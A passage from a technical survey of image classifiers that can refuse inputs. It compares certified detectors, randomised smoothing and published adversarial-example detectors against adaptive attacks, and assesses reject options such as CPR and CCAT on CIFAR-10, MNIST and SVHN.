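| Classifier | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Certified, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained with IBP | 49.49% | 31.56% | 31.03% | 21.88% |
| Plain, trained with IBP-CROWN | 45.98% | 33.06% | 33.94% | 23.20% |
| One refusal output | 44.40% | 36.37% | 33.63% | 32.08% |
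| Several refusal outputs, interval verifier | 43.28% | 38.55% | 33.75% | 35.43% |
| Several refusal outputs, β-CROWN verifier | 43.28% | 42.45% | 33.75% | 37.19% |

The last two rows describe the same networks. At 8/255, several refusal outputs beat one by 6.1 points, but 3.9 of those points come from β-CROWN. The comparison is uneven because the result for one refusal output uses interval bounds.

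At 16/255, certified accuracy is higher than clean accuracy in the last two rows, which should be impossible under robust risk with rejection. The ball includes the unaltered image, so the network either labels a certified image correctly or refuses it when it is unaltered. At least 3.44% of the test images (37.19 minus 33.75) must therefore be refused when clean and still count as successes. The verifier's condition allows this. If the refusal score in the small network on the line were 3 instead of 0.5, the network would refuse both clean inputs and pass the certificate at every radius below 4.

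If clean refusals counted as errors, the certified accuracy in the last row couldn't exceed 33.75% at 16/255. The correction could also be large at 8/255, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

The paper also reports that a PGD attack at 8/255 succeeds on 60.29% of images against the network with several refusal outputs, while β-CROWN certifies an error of at most 57.55%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an attack's success rate cannot exceed a valid upper bound on error. The reported clean errors differ slightly (56.44% and 56.72%), so the figures may come from two different networks, or the two measurements may count refusals differently.

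### Does the factor of two hold for certificates?

Tramèr compares the detector with one refusal output to a certified plain classifier by Zhang and colleagues. He reports that the detector's certified accuracy is 37% at a radius of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, close to the plain classifier's 39% and 33% at half those radii. He takes this as support for his view that, with current techniques, detection is about as hard as classification at half the radius.

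The evidence is suggestive but consists of two pairs of numbers for one data set. The theorems concern the best possible classifiers, so they don't predict that two separately trained networks will match. Certified accuracy also falls slowly as the radius grows, which makes a close match in accuracy easy to get. The detector's certified accuracy at 8/255 is 36.37%. A rough interpolation between the plain results at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 suggests that a plain classifier would reach the same accuracy at about 5.8/255, so the detector's gain in radius is only about 1.4 times. At 16/255 the gain is about 1.8 times.

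Part of the match follows from the doubling theorem and needs no experiment. If a plain classifier is certified, its verifier can perform the theorem's consistency check, which turns the classifier into a rejecting one without a slow search. The plain classifier's certified accuracy at ε/2 then carries over in full to the rejecting classifier at ε, with clean refusals counted as errors. However, the rejecting classifier refuses every clean image that the verifier cannot certify, so its clean accuracy is also only 39%, compared with 44.4% for the network with one refusal output.

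This conversion was possible early on. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) notes that such a certificate will flag every adversarial example in the test set and some clean images. The paper certifies a test error below 5.8% on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, so the conversion gives a rejecting classifier with a risk below 5.8% at a radius of 0.2.

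A specially trained certified detector is worth having only if it has higher certified accuracy than a converted plain classifier, or answers more clean images at the same certified accuracy. At 16/255, the networks with several refusal outputs have a strict certified accuracy of at most 33.75%, compared with 33% for the converted classifier. At 8/255, they have 42.45% compared with 39%, which may be a real advantage, depending on how much of the 42.45% comes from refusing clean images.

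Tramèr thinks his halving theorem is less informative about certified defences than about others. His plausibility test for uncertified detectors assumes that extra computation doesn't improve robustness. Extra computation clearly does help with certification, since anyone with unlimited time could certify a network by checking every image in the ball. So a certified detector that implies a slow certified classifier far better than any known one would not be suspicious. The gain from β-CROWN, which left the network unchanged, is a small practical example of extra computation improving certification. The computation needed rises quickly. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors in each machine for its CIFAR-10 experiments, including exact verification.

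### The plain classifiers have moved on

Recent work on certified training has further improved plain classifiers. One approach is distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating a "teacher" network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses teachers that withstand attacks in tests but have no proof of robustness. It leaves CIFAR-10 at 8/255 out of its comparison with earlier work because Lipschitz-based methods have been the undisputed best at that radius. The 33% that Tramèr used for plain classifiers at 8/255 is therefore out of date.

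Lipschitz-based methods limit how fast a network's scores can change, so they don't need interval calculations. If moving an input by a distance d changes one label's lead over another by at most L·d, a lead of m can't disappear within a distance of m/L.

Adding a reject option to these networks takes almost no extra computation. The classifier refuses whenever the top label leads the runner-up by Lε/2 or less, so it answers on a clean image whose correct label has a larger lead. Moving that image by ε lowers the correct label's lead over any wrong label by at most Lε. A wrong label can then lead by less than Lε/2, and the classifier refuses. The condition on the clean image is the same as for a plain certificate at ε/2, so the reject option doubles the certified radius with a single run of the network.

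*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tests its CIFAR-10 classifiers at 2/255 and 8/255, which it describes as the practice in recent work. By the conversion, these results also hold for rejecting classifiers at 4/255 and 16/255, respectively. The networks with refusal outputs have certified results at 8/255 and 16/255, so the two approaches can be compared directly only at 16/255. Better plain classifiers at 8/255 therefore raise the standard for new certified detectors at 16/255.

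### Patches: detecting them or seeing past them

Researchers who study adversarial patches distinguish certified detection, where the classifier may refuse a patched image, from certified recovery, where it must label the image correctly despite the patch. Methods for certifying either one can work by covering parts of the image.

Suppose the adversary can paint one 5×5 patch anywhere on a 32×32 image. A set of 49 masks, each 8×8 and spaced four pixels apart, guarantees that at least one mask covers the whole patch. For detection, the classifier runs the network on all 49 masked copies and answers only if the labels agree. The copy whose mask hides the patch is identical to a masked copy of the clean image. If the network labels that copy correctly, the classifier can only give the correct label or abstain. Every clean image that the classifier answers correctly is therefore certified, so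 certified accuracy equals clean accuracy.

Recovering the correct label requires pairs of masks. The classifier looks for a first mask for which the label stays the same whichever second mask is added, and outputs that label. If the network labels all 1,225 doubly masked copies of the clean image correctly, the mask that hides the patch passes this test with the correct label. Any other mask that passes shares one doubly masked copy with it, so its label must also be correct.

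The 1,225 masked copies used for recovery include the 49 single-mask copies used for detection, so a given network certifies at least as many images for detection as for recovery at the same patch size. Recovery also requires the network to recognise an image with up to an eighth of its pixels masked, instead of a sixteenth, and takes 25 times as many runs.

A classifier can use the same 1,225 copies to detect two patches, by refusing unless it gives every copy the same label. The condition on the clean image is the same as for recovering from one patch, as expected from the general equivalence between two-patch detection and one-patch recovery. Applying that equivalence usually requires an infeasible search through images, but masks make both directions practical.

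Voting gives another kind of certificate. A network classifies each of the 32 vertical strips that are four pixels wide (some wrap around the edge), and each strip votes for a label. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight strips, so it can lower the correct label's lead by at most 16 votes. Recovery therefore requires a lead of more than 16 on the clean image. If the classifier refuses whenever the lead is eight or less, detection requires a clean lead of only more than eight, because the patch can then put a wrong label ahead by at most seven. The threshold for detection is half the threshold for recovery, the same factor of two as before.

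### Abstention in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also produces classifiers that sometimes abstain, but for a different reason. It starts with any network and adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times. The smoothed classifier's label is the one that the network gives most often. If that label has a probability p above 1/2, it stays the same within an ordinary (ℓ₂) distance of

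$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

from the input, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The classifier can't compute p exactly, so it estimates p from samples and uses a lower limit that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", the lower limit is about 0.87, and with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is about 0.28. If only 520 do, the lower limit is about 0.47, so "cat" might not be the majority label and the classifier abstains. With 100,000 samples and the same 52% share, the lower limit rises to about 0.515, and the classifier returns "cat" with a radius of about 0.009.

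This abstention means that the statistical test was inconclusive. It does not show whether the image was tampered with. It can happen on a clean image near a decision boundary, and drawing more samples can resolve it. If an adversary moves an image deep into the region of another class, the classifier confidently returns the wrong label with a certified radius, because the certificate proves only that the label is constant around the submitted image.

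How to count these abstentions depends on the purpose of the experiment. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which applies certified robustness to privacy, reports them when it measures certified radii, since leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. When it tests attacks that try to extract information from the model's answers, it makes the classifier always return a label. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the model abstained, making the defence look better than it is.

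Smoothing can still provide a genuine detector through the conversion described above, if the classifier refuses whenever the certified radius is below ε/2. The guarantee then holds only with the chosen confidence. At 99.9% confidence, an attacker who can submit the same altered image 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, might expect up to one false certificate.

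## Whether published detectors withstand attacks aimed at them

Most published detectors have no certificates. Their designers add a refusal rule to an ordinary network and measure how often it catches altered images. That measurement is informative about robust risk with rejection only if the attacks were strong and the designers counted every kind of error.

### How add-on detectors work

Some detectors are networks trained to recognise altered images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a classifier an extra output class and trained it to assign adversarial examples to that class. It caught over 80% of them on two of three data sets, and on the third the adversary needed perturbations more than 150% larger. Other researchers leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to tell clean inputs from altered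 ones.

Other detectors use statistical tests. Feinman and colleagues (2017) estimate how common an image's feature vector is among training images with the same label. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) measure variation along directions in pixel space where clean images hardly vary but adversarial examples often do. Grosse and colleagues also test whole batches of inputs, and found that 50 adversarial examples are usually enough to show a difference from clean data. A batch test doesn't identify which inputs to refuse, so it can't serve as a reject option by itself.

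A third type of detector transforms the input or the network and checks whether the network's answer changes. It may blur the image, add noise to it, or switch off random parts of the network (dropout). Roth and colleagues (2019) compare the network's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies, assuming that noise changes the scores more for an adversarial example than for a clean image.

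Grosse and colleagues argue that detection has to be possible in principle, because a classifier would label adversarial examples correctly if they followed the same distribution as the training data. But this shows only that a given attack's outputs differ from clean data in some way. An adversary who learns what the detector checks for can switch to a different attack. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that their method is vulnerable to stronger attacks based on optimisation.

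### From detection rates to robust risk

A detector usually gives each input a suspicion score and refuses inputs that score above a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it refuses, and its false negative rate is the share of adversarial inputs it accepts. Lowering the threshold raises the false positive rate and lowers the false negative rate.

Many papers condense this trade-off into one number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher score than a random clean one. Two detectors with the same AUC can behave very differently:

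- Detector A gives 5% of adversarial inputs a lower score than any clean input, and the other 95% a higher score than any clean input. Its AUC is 0.95, and it catches 95% of attacks without refusing a single clean input.
- Detector B gives 5% of clean inputs a higher score than any adversarial input, and the other 95% a lower score than any adversarial input. Its AUC is also 0.95. With a threshold that refuses 1% of clean inputs, it catches nothing.

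The AUC also leaves out the clean inputs that the classifier mislabels. Tramèr therefore uses the two error rates at a fixed threshold. Robust risk with rejection counts refused clean inputs, mislabelled clean inputs and accepted attacks, so it is at most the sum of the three rates:

$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR} + R(f),$$

where R(f) is the classifier's error on clean inputs before any refusals.

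Adding a detector's clean error, false negative rate and false positive rate gives an upper bound on its risk, but the bound can be far too high because one image may count more than once. A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) has a clean error of 5%, a false negative rate of up to 19% and a false positive rate of up to 20%. These add up to a bound of 44%, so its robust accuracy is at least 56%. If all the mislabelled and missed images were also among the wrongly refused ones, the risk would be 20% and the robust accuracy 80%.

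A weak attack causes an error in the other direction, because it underestimates the false negative rate. The bound is valid only if that rate is the one under the best possible attack. Robust risk depends on whether any point in the ball fools the classifier, and a failed attack shows only that the points it tried don't. If a detector's inventors test only fixed attacks, chosen without regard to the detector, the true false negative rate could be 100% whatever they measured.

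### What fourteen detectors claim

Tramèr surveyed 14 detectors, chosen partly because their published results allow this calculation. He treated detection rates against fixed attacks as if they were worst-case rates, then compared each detector's resulting robust accuracy at ε with that of the best plain classifier he knew of at ε/2. Twelve of the 14 claims imply a plain classifier more robust than that one.

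The largest gaps are hard to believe. Miller and colleagues (2019) published rates for a CIFAR-10 detector that imply a robust accuracy of at least 75% at an ℓ₂ radius of 2.9. An adversary who spreads this perturbation evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers changes each by about 13/255. By the halving theorem, a slow plain classifier built from this detector would have a robust accuracy of at least 75% at radius 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The new classifier would cut the error rate under attack from 70% to at most 25% without any new training examples. If some images count twice in the bound, the implied accuracy is even higher.

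The published results for another detector, by Raghuram and colleagues, are better than any classifier could achieve. On MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits, they imply a robust accuracy of at least 74% at an ℓ₂ radius of 8.9, or a risk of at most 26%. Tramèr points out that this radius is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. If a clean 4 and a clean 9 are within 8.9 of each other, the adversary can turn one into the other, and the classifier must fail on at least one of them. If most images can be paired this way, the classifier's risk is close to 50% or higher.

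Other gaps are too small to be suspicious. On ImageNet, a much larger data set of photographs with 1,000 classes, one detector has a claimed score of 7% at a radius of 26/255, compared with 5% for a plain classifier at half that radius. Another has a claimed score of 98% on MNIST, compared with 94%. So the count of 12 out of 14 exaggerates how many claims are clearly wrong, though the worst are off by 45 points or more.

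### The same claims against classifiers of 2026

Plain classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, so some of the claims might now be plausible. The four detectors with claimed robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 are by Ma and Liu (2019), Roth and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2018), and Li and colleagues (2019). The last column of the table uses the RobustBench figures that Bunzel compiled in 2026. RobustBench tests at 8/255. A network's robust accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, so the result at 8/255 is an upper limit for larger radii and a lower limit for smaller ones. At 2/255, the upper limit is the highest clean accuracy of any listed network.

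| Detector | Claim | Implied plain classifier | Best plain classifier in Tramèr's survey | Best listed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | 96% at 4/255 | 96% at 2/255 | 85% | at most 95.2% |
| Roth and colleagues | 66% at 8/255 | 66% at 4/255 | 79% | at least 75.28% |
| Lee and colleagues | 81% at 20/255 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | at most 75.28% |
| Li and colleagues | 80% at 26/255 | 80% at 13/255 | 44% | at most 75.28% |

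The claims by Lee and by Li are still implausible, probably by more than the table shows. The plain classifier in Tramèr's survey lost 20 points of accuracy between 4/255 and 10/255 and another 15 by 13/255. If the current leader loses accuracy at a similar rate, its accuracy is roughly two thirds at 10/255 and a little over half at 13/255. The claim by Ma and Liu is less clearly implausible, because a network trained only for 2/255 might keep more of its clean accuracy than the listed networks, most of which were trained for 8/255.

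*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% at 8/255 for a classifier that uses randomness, slightly above the leaderboard figure. The 76.63% is self-reported, and even if it is correct, it doesn't support a claim of 80% at 13/255.

RobustBench uses a radius of 0.5 for ℓ₂ perturbations, and the 20 CIFAR-10 networks it lists average 76.36% accuracy at that radius. The detector by Miller and colleagues would imply about the same accuracy at a radius nearly three times as large, which still looks implausible. The gap for the detector by Feinman and colleagues was only 7 points (43% against 36%), so better classifiers may have closed it by now.

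On ImageNet, the claim for Hendrycks and Gimpel's method implies 76% accuracy at 5/255. This isn't credible either, because the 30 listed networks average 46.69% at 4/255 and only 73.12% on clean images. Ma and Liu's second claim, 68% at 2/255, implies 68% at 1/255, which may now be believable because the ten most robust networks average 77.94% on clean images.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-evaluated ten detectors from seven papers, including those by Grosse, Feinman, and Hendrycks and Gimpel. They considered an attacker who doesn't know a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its type but not its parameters.

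Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. The original papers had mostly tested them on fast, simple attacks. One detector that uses a network's inner layers caught 99% of the examples from such attacks. Against a stronger attack that did not target the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner managed to train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images.

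Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, and an attacker who knew each detector evaded all of them. They measured the average ℓ₂ distance this attacker had to move an image to get a chosen wrong label accepted.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Extra "adversarial" class | 2.26 | under 5% more than without |
| Second network that reads the image | 2.31 | under 5% more than without |
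| Second network that reads inner layers | not tested | 0.227 |
| Rarity of the feature vector | 3.81 | ineffective |
| Dropout | 3.68 | 1.1 |

Blurring the image made no difference. Dropout did best, and Carlini and Wagner consider it the only one of the ten they didn't completely break. Attacks on CIFAR-10 had to change the image by about five times as much, but people still couldn't see the changes. This doesn't contradict the halving theorem, because the theorem compares a rejecting classifier with the best possible plain one, while the fivefold gain is over an undefended network with almost no robustness.

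Knowing the detector's parameters made little difference to the attacker. Adversarial examples made for a copy of the extra-class network that was trained on different images fooled the original 98% of the time. Their perturbations were only 4% larger than those needed against an undefended network.

The batch test also couldn't distinguish adversarial examples from clean ones with 100 MNIST images, or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

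Hendrycks and Gimpel's detection method shows why a test on one data set can mislead. It detected ordinary adversarial examples on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image borders, which are black in nearly every clean digit but are changed slightly by typical attacks. The difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such borders. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid this signal by leaving the borders unchanged.

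### Thirteen defences in 2020

The share of researchers who tested their own defences with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). To find out whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 defences from leading conferences. They reduced the robustness of every one below what its inventors had claimed. They contacted all the inventors before publication, and those of 12 defences confirmed the results.

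Five of the 13 could refuse inputs:

- Roth and colleagues had claimed that their noise test detects 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The re-evaluation found an attack that always fooled the classifier and was never detected.
- Li and colleagues had combined a classifier based on a generative model with a rule that refuses unusual class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 the new attack succeeded every time.
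- A detector by Hu and colleagues (2019) checks two properties at once, whether an image withstands noise and whether it is close to a decision boundary. Its accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no attacks detected.
- A detector for speech recognition compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. The attack fooled it every time, and the median change to the sound wave rose only from 41 to 46 units, on a scale of 65,536.
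- Yin and colleagues (2020) had trained their detectors adversarially. One version fell from 55% to 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, with 5% of clean images refused, and another from 30% to 11%.

Only the last of these kept any substantial robustness, and it relied on adversarial training.

The original tests failed in less obvious ways than those of 2017. Some researchers reused an attack that had broken an older defence without adapting it to theirs. Others designed an attack whose objective didn't match fooling the defence, so even a perfect search could have found nothing. Yin and colleagues made this second mistake, though their evaluation otherwise looked sound to Tramèr and colleagues. Hu and colleagues used an implementation of PGD that left out a standard step. Their published results showed two versions of their attack succeeding 8.5% and 32% of the time, when the two should have performed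 almost equally.

Six of the 14 detectors in Tramèr's later survey also appear in one of these two re-evaluations. Five of them fail his plausibility test, as expected. The sixth, the noise test by Roth and colleagues, passes comfortably, with 66% against 79%. Failing the test is a reason to doubt a claim, but a claim modest enough to pass can be just as wrong.

### What a sound evaluation reports

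Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole curve of detection rates against false positive rates. Tramèr asks for the robust risk with rejection, which can be compared directly with the robust risk of plain classifiers at half the radius. Chen and colleagues would add the robustness curve, since a detector with a low risk may still reject barely altered images.

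*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the designers change the detector in response, they need a new adaptive attack, just as they would need fresh test data after tuning a model on the old. The paper also recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each fool a detector on 30% of images, averaging their results gives 70% robust accuracy, but if they have no images in common, the true figure is at most 40%.

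*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests against non-adaptive attacks necessary but "of very limited utility". They mainly serve as a check on the adaptive attack, which should do at least as well. Tramèr and colleagues saw it as a warning sign that a defence scored about the same against both kinds of attack.

Some checks on the attack need no knowledge of the detector. Adding search steps and random starting points should make little difference to the result. They lowered the accuracy of Yin's detectors by only one more point, which is part of why Tramèr and colleagues trust their final figures. Accuracy should also collapse at a very large radius. For plain classifiers on MNIST, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 is enough, because the adversary can turn every image into the same grey square. A rejecting classifier can legitimately refuse the grey square, so the test needs a larger radius,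 at which the adversary can reach clean images of other classes. If a detector still scores well there, as the MNIST detector does at a radius of 8.9, its evaluation is faulty.

Detectors that use randomness need to be tested repeatedly on the same image. On any one run, the classifier by Li and colleagues mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered digits by chance, so an attacker could have submitted the same image until the classifier mislabelled it.

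Automated tools can do part of this testing. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts. For 10 of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that RobustBench uses. *Auto-ART* (2026) adds a check for gradient masking, where a defence disrupts an attack's search without removing the adversarial examples. The check flagged 11 of 12 known cases, an encouraging result from a small sample. Auto-ART's ten test networks come from RobustBench, and none of them can reject an input.

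Tramèr and colleagues noted in 2020 that tools like AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors, and argued that no automated tool will ever be enough to test any defence. The record of broken defences supports their caution. Besides the ten detectors of 2017 and the 13 defences of 2020, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks circumvented seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference. It finds that adversarial training still holds up in tests, though it scales poorly and protects only against the type of perturbation used in training.

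## What adversarially trained classifiers gain from rejecting

Adversarial training has held up better than the add-on detectors, so several groups have combined it with a reject option. An adversarially trained network labels about half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a rule that refused every altered image would discard those correct answers. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that the rule should instead refuse inputs that the network mislabels, whatever caused the mistake.

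### Refusing low-confidence answers

Pang and colleagues first tried an ordinary confidence threshold on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, set to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy among the accepted CIFAR-10 images rose from 53.58% to 57.23%. On a network trained without attacks, accuracy stayed at about 0.2% with the threshold.

They compare this with an ideal rule that uses the true confidence, which is the probability the network gives to the correct label. When a network's top probability is above 1/2, the true confidence is above 1/2 if the answer is right and below 1/2 if it is wrong, because the probabilities sum to 1. Rejecting inputs with low true confidence would raise accuracy under the same attack to 88.75%, but it requires knowing the correct label.

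Pang and colleagues therefore train a small extra network A to estimate it. A outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the rectified confidence is

$$R(x) = c(x)\,A(x),$$

where c is the ordinary confidence. Ideally A is 1 when the answer is right and shrinks R to the true confidence when it is wrong. They prove that if A is within ξ/2 of this ideal, and c is above 1/(2 − ξ), then R is above 1/2 for every right answer and below 1/2 for every wrong one. For a right answer, A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so R is above 1/2. For a wrong answer, the true confidence is at most 1 − c, so

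$$R \;\le\; (1-c) + \frac{c\,\xi}{2} \;=\; 1 - c\Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big) \;<\; \frac12 .$$

With ξ = 0.5, for example, A may be off by 0.25, and the rule must reject any input whose confidence is below 2/3. If A always outputs 1/2, then ξ = 1 and the rule must reject every input.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that A is accurate at the attacked input. An attacker who knows the rule can look for an input where the label and A are both wrong. When Chen and colleagues ran such an attack at 8/255, rectified confidence had a robust accuracy of 48.8% with refusals allowed, against 50.0% for a plain confidence threshold. They measured both on 1,000 images, so the difference is within sampling error, but the results show no sign of the advantage the theorem suggests.

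### Training a network to be unsure

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, change what the network learns about altered images. Ordinary adversarial training demands the correct label with full confidence everywhere in the ball, and the network's behaviour just outside the ball is then unpredictable. Their method, CCAT, asks for less confidence the further an image has moved. For a change δ, the target is a mixture that gives weight λ to the correct label and spreads the rest evenly over all the classes, with

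$$\lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{10} .$$

At the edge of the perturbation ball, the training target gives every label equal probability. This is meant to make the network unsure about changes it never saw in training too, so that a confidence threshold rejects them. The attack used in training searches for the point where the probability of a wrong label is highest, because a mistake passes the threshold only if the network is confident in it.

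The exponent of 10 makes λ fall very quickly. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the threshold that accepts 99% of correctly labelled clean images was about 0.6. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct label drops below 0.6 once the perturbation exceeds about 6% of the radius. A network that learned its targets perfectly would reject nearly everything beyond that point, including images it could easily have labelled.

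Chen and colleagues found this in practice with CCAT, the method behind their handwritten-digit example, in which the classifier refuses a barely altered version of nearly every test image. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, their attack found an altered version of every test image that the classifier either refused or mislabeled. This held even when a refusal counted as an error only within a twentieth of the radius, which on CIFAR-10 is less than half a brightness level.

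Stutz and colleagues found that CCAT helped mainly against unfamiliar attacks. They trained it on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03, just under 8/255, and compared it with two adversarially trained networks that could also reject low-confidence inputs.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5–18.3% | 6.7% |
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 59.9–62.7% | 68.4% |
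| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 90.3–93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 98.3–98.4% | 52.2% |
| Any ten pixels | 72.3–74.4% | 23.0% |

These error rates cover only images with at least one accepted version, so they are more lenient than robust risk with rejection. If a classifier rejects every version of 10 images out of 100 and accepts a wrong label for 45 others, its error is 50% by this measure (45 of 90) and 55% by robust risk with rejection, which also counts the 10 rejected images as errors.

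On SVHN, the best single attack run fooled CCAT on 23.6% of images, while all 84 runs combined fooled it on 39.1%. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the larger gap to mean that CCAT is harder to attack, but it could equally mean that their search was still far from the worst-case perturbations.

Chen and colleagues' results support the second reading. When they searched separately for each wrong label and tried several step sizes, CCAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 43.7% under the older attack to 27.7%. At 16/255 it fell from 38.2% to 8.8%. They used only ℓ∞ attacks, so the good results against ℓ2 changes and changes to a few pixels may still stand.

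Stutz and colleagues also offer a theoretical example with two points exactly ε apart and different labels. Adversarial training at radius ε puts conflicting labels on the same inputs, so the classifier learns to give both points the more common label. CCAT can label both clean points correctly. This shows that it can be accurate here, but doesn't support their claim that it is also robust. An adversary with radius ε can still turn each point into the other, so a classifier that accepts both points and labels them correctly is wrong on both under attack, while one that always gives the same label is still right about one.

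### Searching nearby for a different label

Chen and colleagues' own method, CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection), needs no special training. It takes any adversarially trained network and adds a short search before each answer:

1. Run the network on the input and note the label.
2. Starting from the input, take ten PGD steps that make this label less likely, without leaving a ball whose size is called the consistency radius.
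3. Run the network on the end point. If the label has changed, refuse, and otherwise output the label.

This is the consistency check from Tramèr's doubling theorem, with gradient descent in place of the exhaustive search. The change makes the check computationally practical, with ten extra forward and backward passes per image, but removes the guarantee. An attacker now only needs a misclassified point where ten steps of PGD fail to find another label, rather than a point surrounded entirely by one wrong label. The search has no random start, so the attacker can also compute its result in advance.

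For an attack radius of 8/255, the theorem requires a consistency radius of 4/255, but Chen and colleagues use only 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. They chose the largest radius at which CPR still accepted about 95% of the clean images that the network labels correctly.

### Two kinds of attack

Stratified risk counts both rejections of barely altered images and wrong labels anywhere in the perturbation ball. Finding these two kinds of error requires opposite attacks, which Chen and colleagues call inner and outer.

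Against CPR, the main inner attack looks for a nearby point where the network's confidence is as low as possible, since a few PGD steps from there will probably change the label. The strongest outer attack looks for a point where the network assigns a high probability to the same wrong label both at that point and at the end of CPR's search. The search has no usable gradient, so the attack runs the full search but computes the gradient as if the search left its input unchanged.

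Robust accuracy depended on the outer attack. One CPR network kept 61.5% on CIFAR-10 and 71.1% on SVHN under AutoAttack, but only 57.2% and 62.9% under the attack aimed at CPR. No inner attack was best on every network. On one MNIST network, the attack that minimises confidence left 7.6% of images never refused, and another left 0.4%. On a second network, the same two attacks left 50.9% and 65.8%. Chen and colleagues therefore count an image as a failure if any of their attacks succeeds on it.

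### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows their results for small ResNet-20 networks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that rewards similar predictions on clean and altered images. The third column is calculated from their rejection rates and their accuracy on accepted images. The last two columns show robust accuracy when the network may reject altered images.

| Classifier | Clean images refused | Clean images labelled correctly | 8/255 | 16/255 |
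|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| with confidence threshold | 13.0% | 78.8% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| with CPR | 9.6% | 80.5% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES | 0% | 82.1% | 48.7% | 15.2% |
| with confidence threshold | 9.6% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| with CPR | 9.6% | 78.0% | 57.1% | 21.9% |
| Rectified confidence | 12.1% | 78.6% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Extra refusal output | 2.1% | 86.3% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
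| CCAT | 9.1% | 84.7% | 27.7% | 8.8% |

All the networks were trained at 8/255. The extra refusal output follows the design of the certified detectors, but Chen and colleagues trained it with PGD instead of provable bounds. Confidence thresholds lower clean accuracy by four to six points and gain one or two points under attack, which is a poor trade. CPR lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount and gains eight or nine points under attack.

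When rejecting an altered image carries no penalty (a step rejection loss at α₀ = 0), TRADES with CPR has a total robust loss of 0.429 at 8/255 and 0.781 at 16/255, compared with 0.500 and 0.849 for TRADES with a confidence threshold. Penalizing these rejections changes the results little. Under the linear ramp, the strictest penalty tested, TRADES with CPR has a loss of 0.457 at 8/255. TRADES without a reject option has a loss of 0.513 under any of the penalties.

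### Does the theorem explain the gain?

The gain is roughly as large as theory predicts for such a small consistency radius. If rejecting an altered image doesn't count as an error, a perfect check makes a classifier at attack radius ε at least as robust as its base network is at ε minus the consistency radius. On CIFAR-10, a perfect check would make CPR at least as robust at 8/255 as its base network is at 6.6/255, and at least as robust at 16/255 as its base network is at 14.6/255. Chen and colleagues don't report the base network's accuracy at these smaller radii, but linear interpolation between the accuracies they do report gives a rough estimate.

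| Base network and attack radius | Estimated accuracy of the base network at the reduced radius | Measured accuracy with CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 54.1% | 56.7% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 54.6% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 17.3% | 17.1% |
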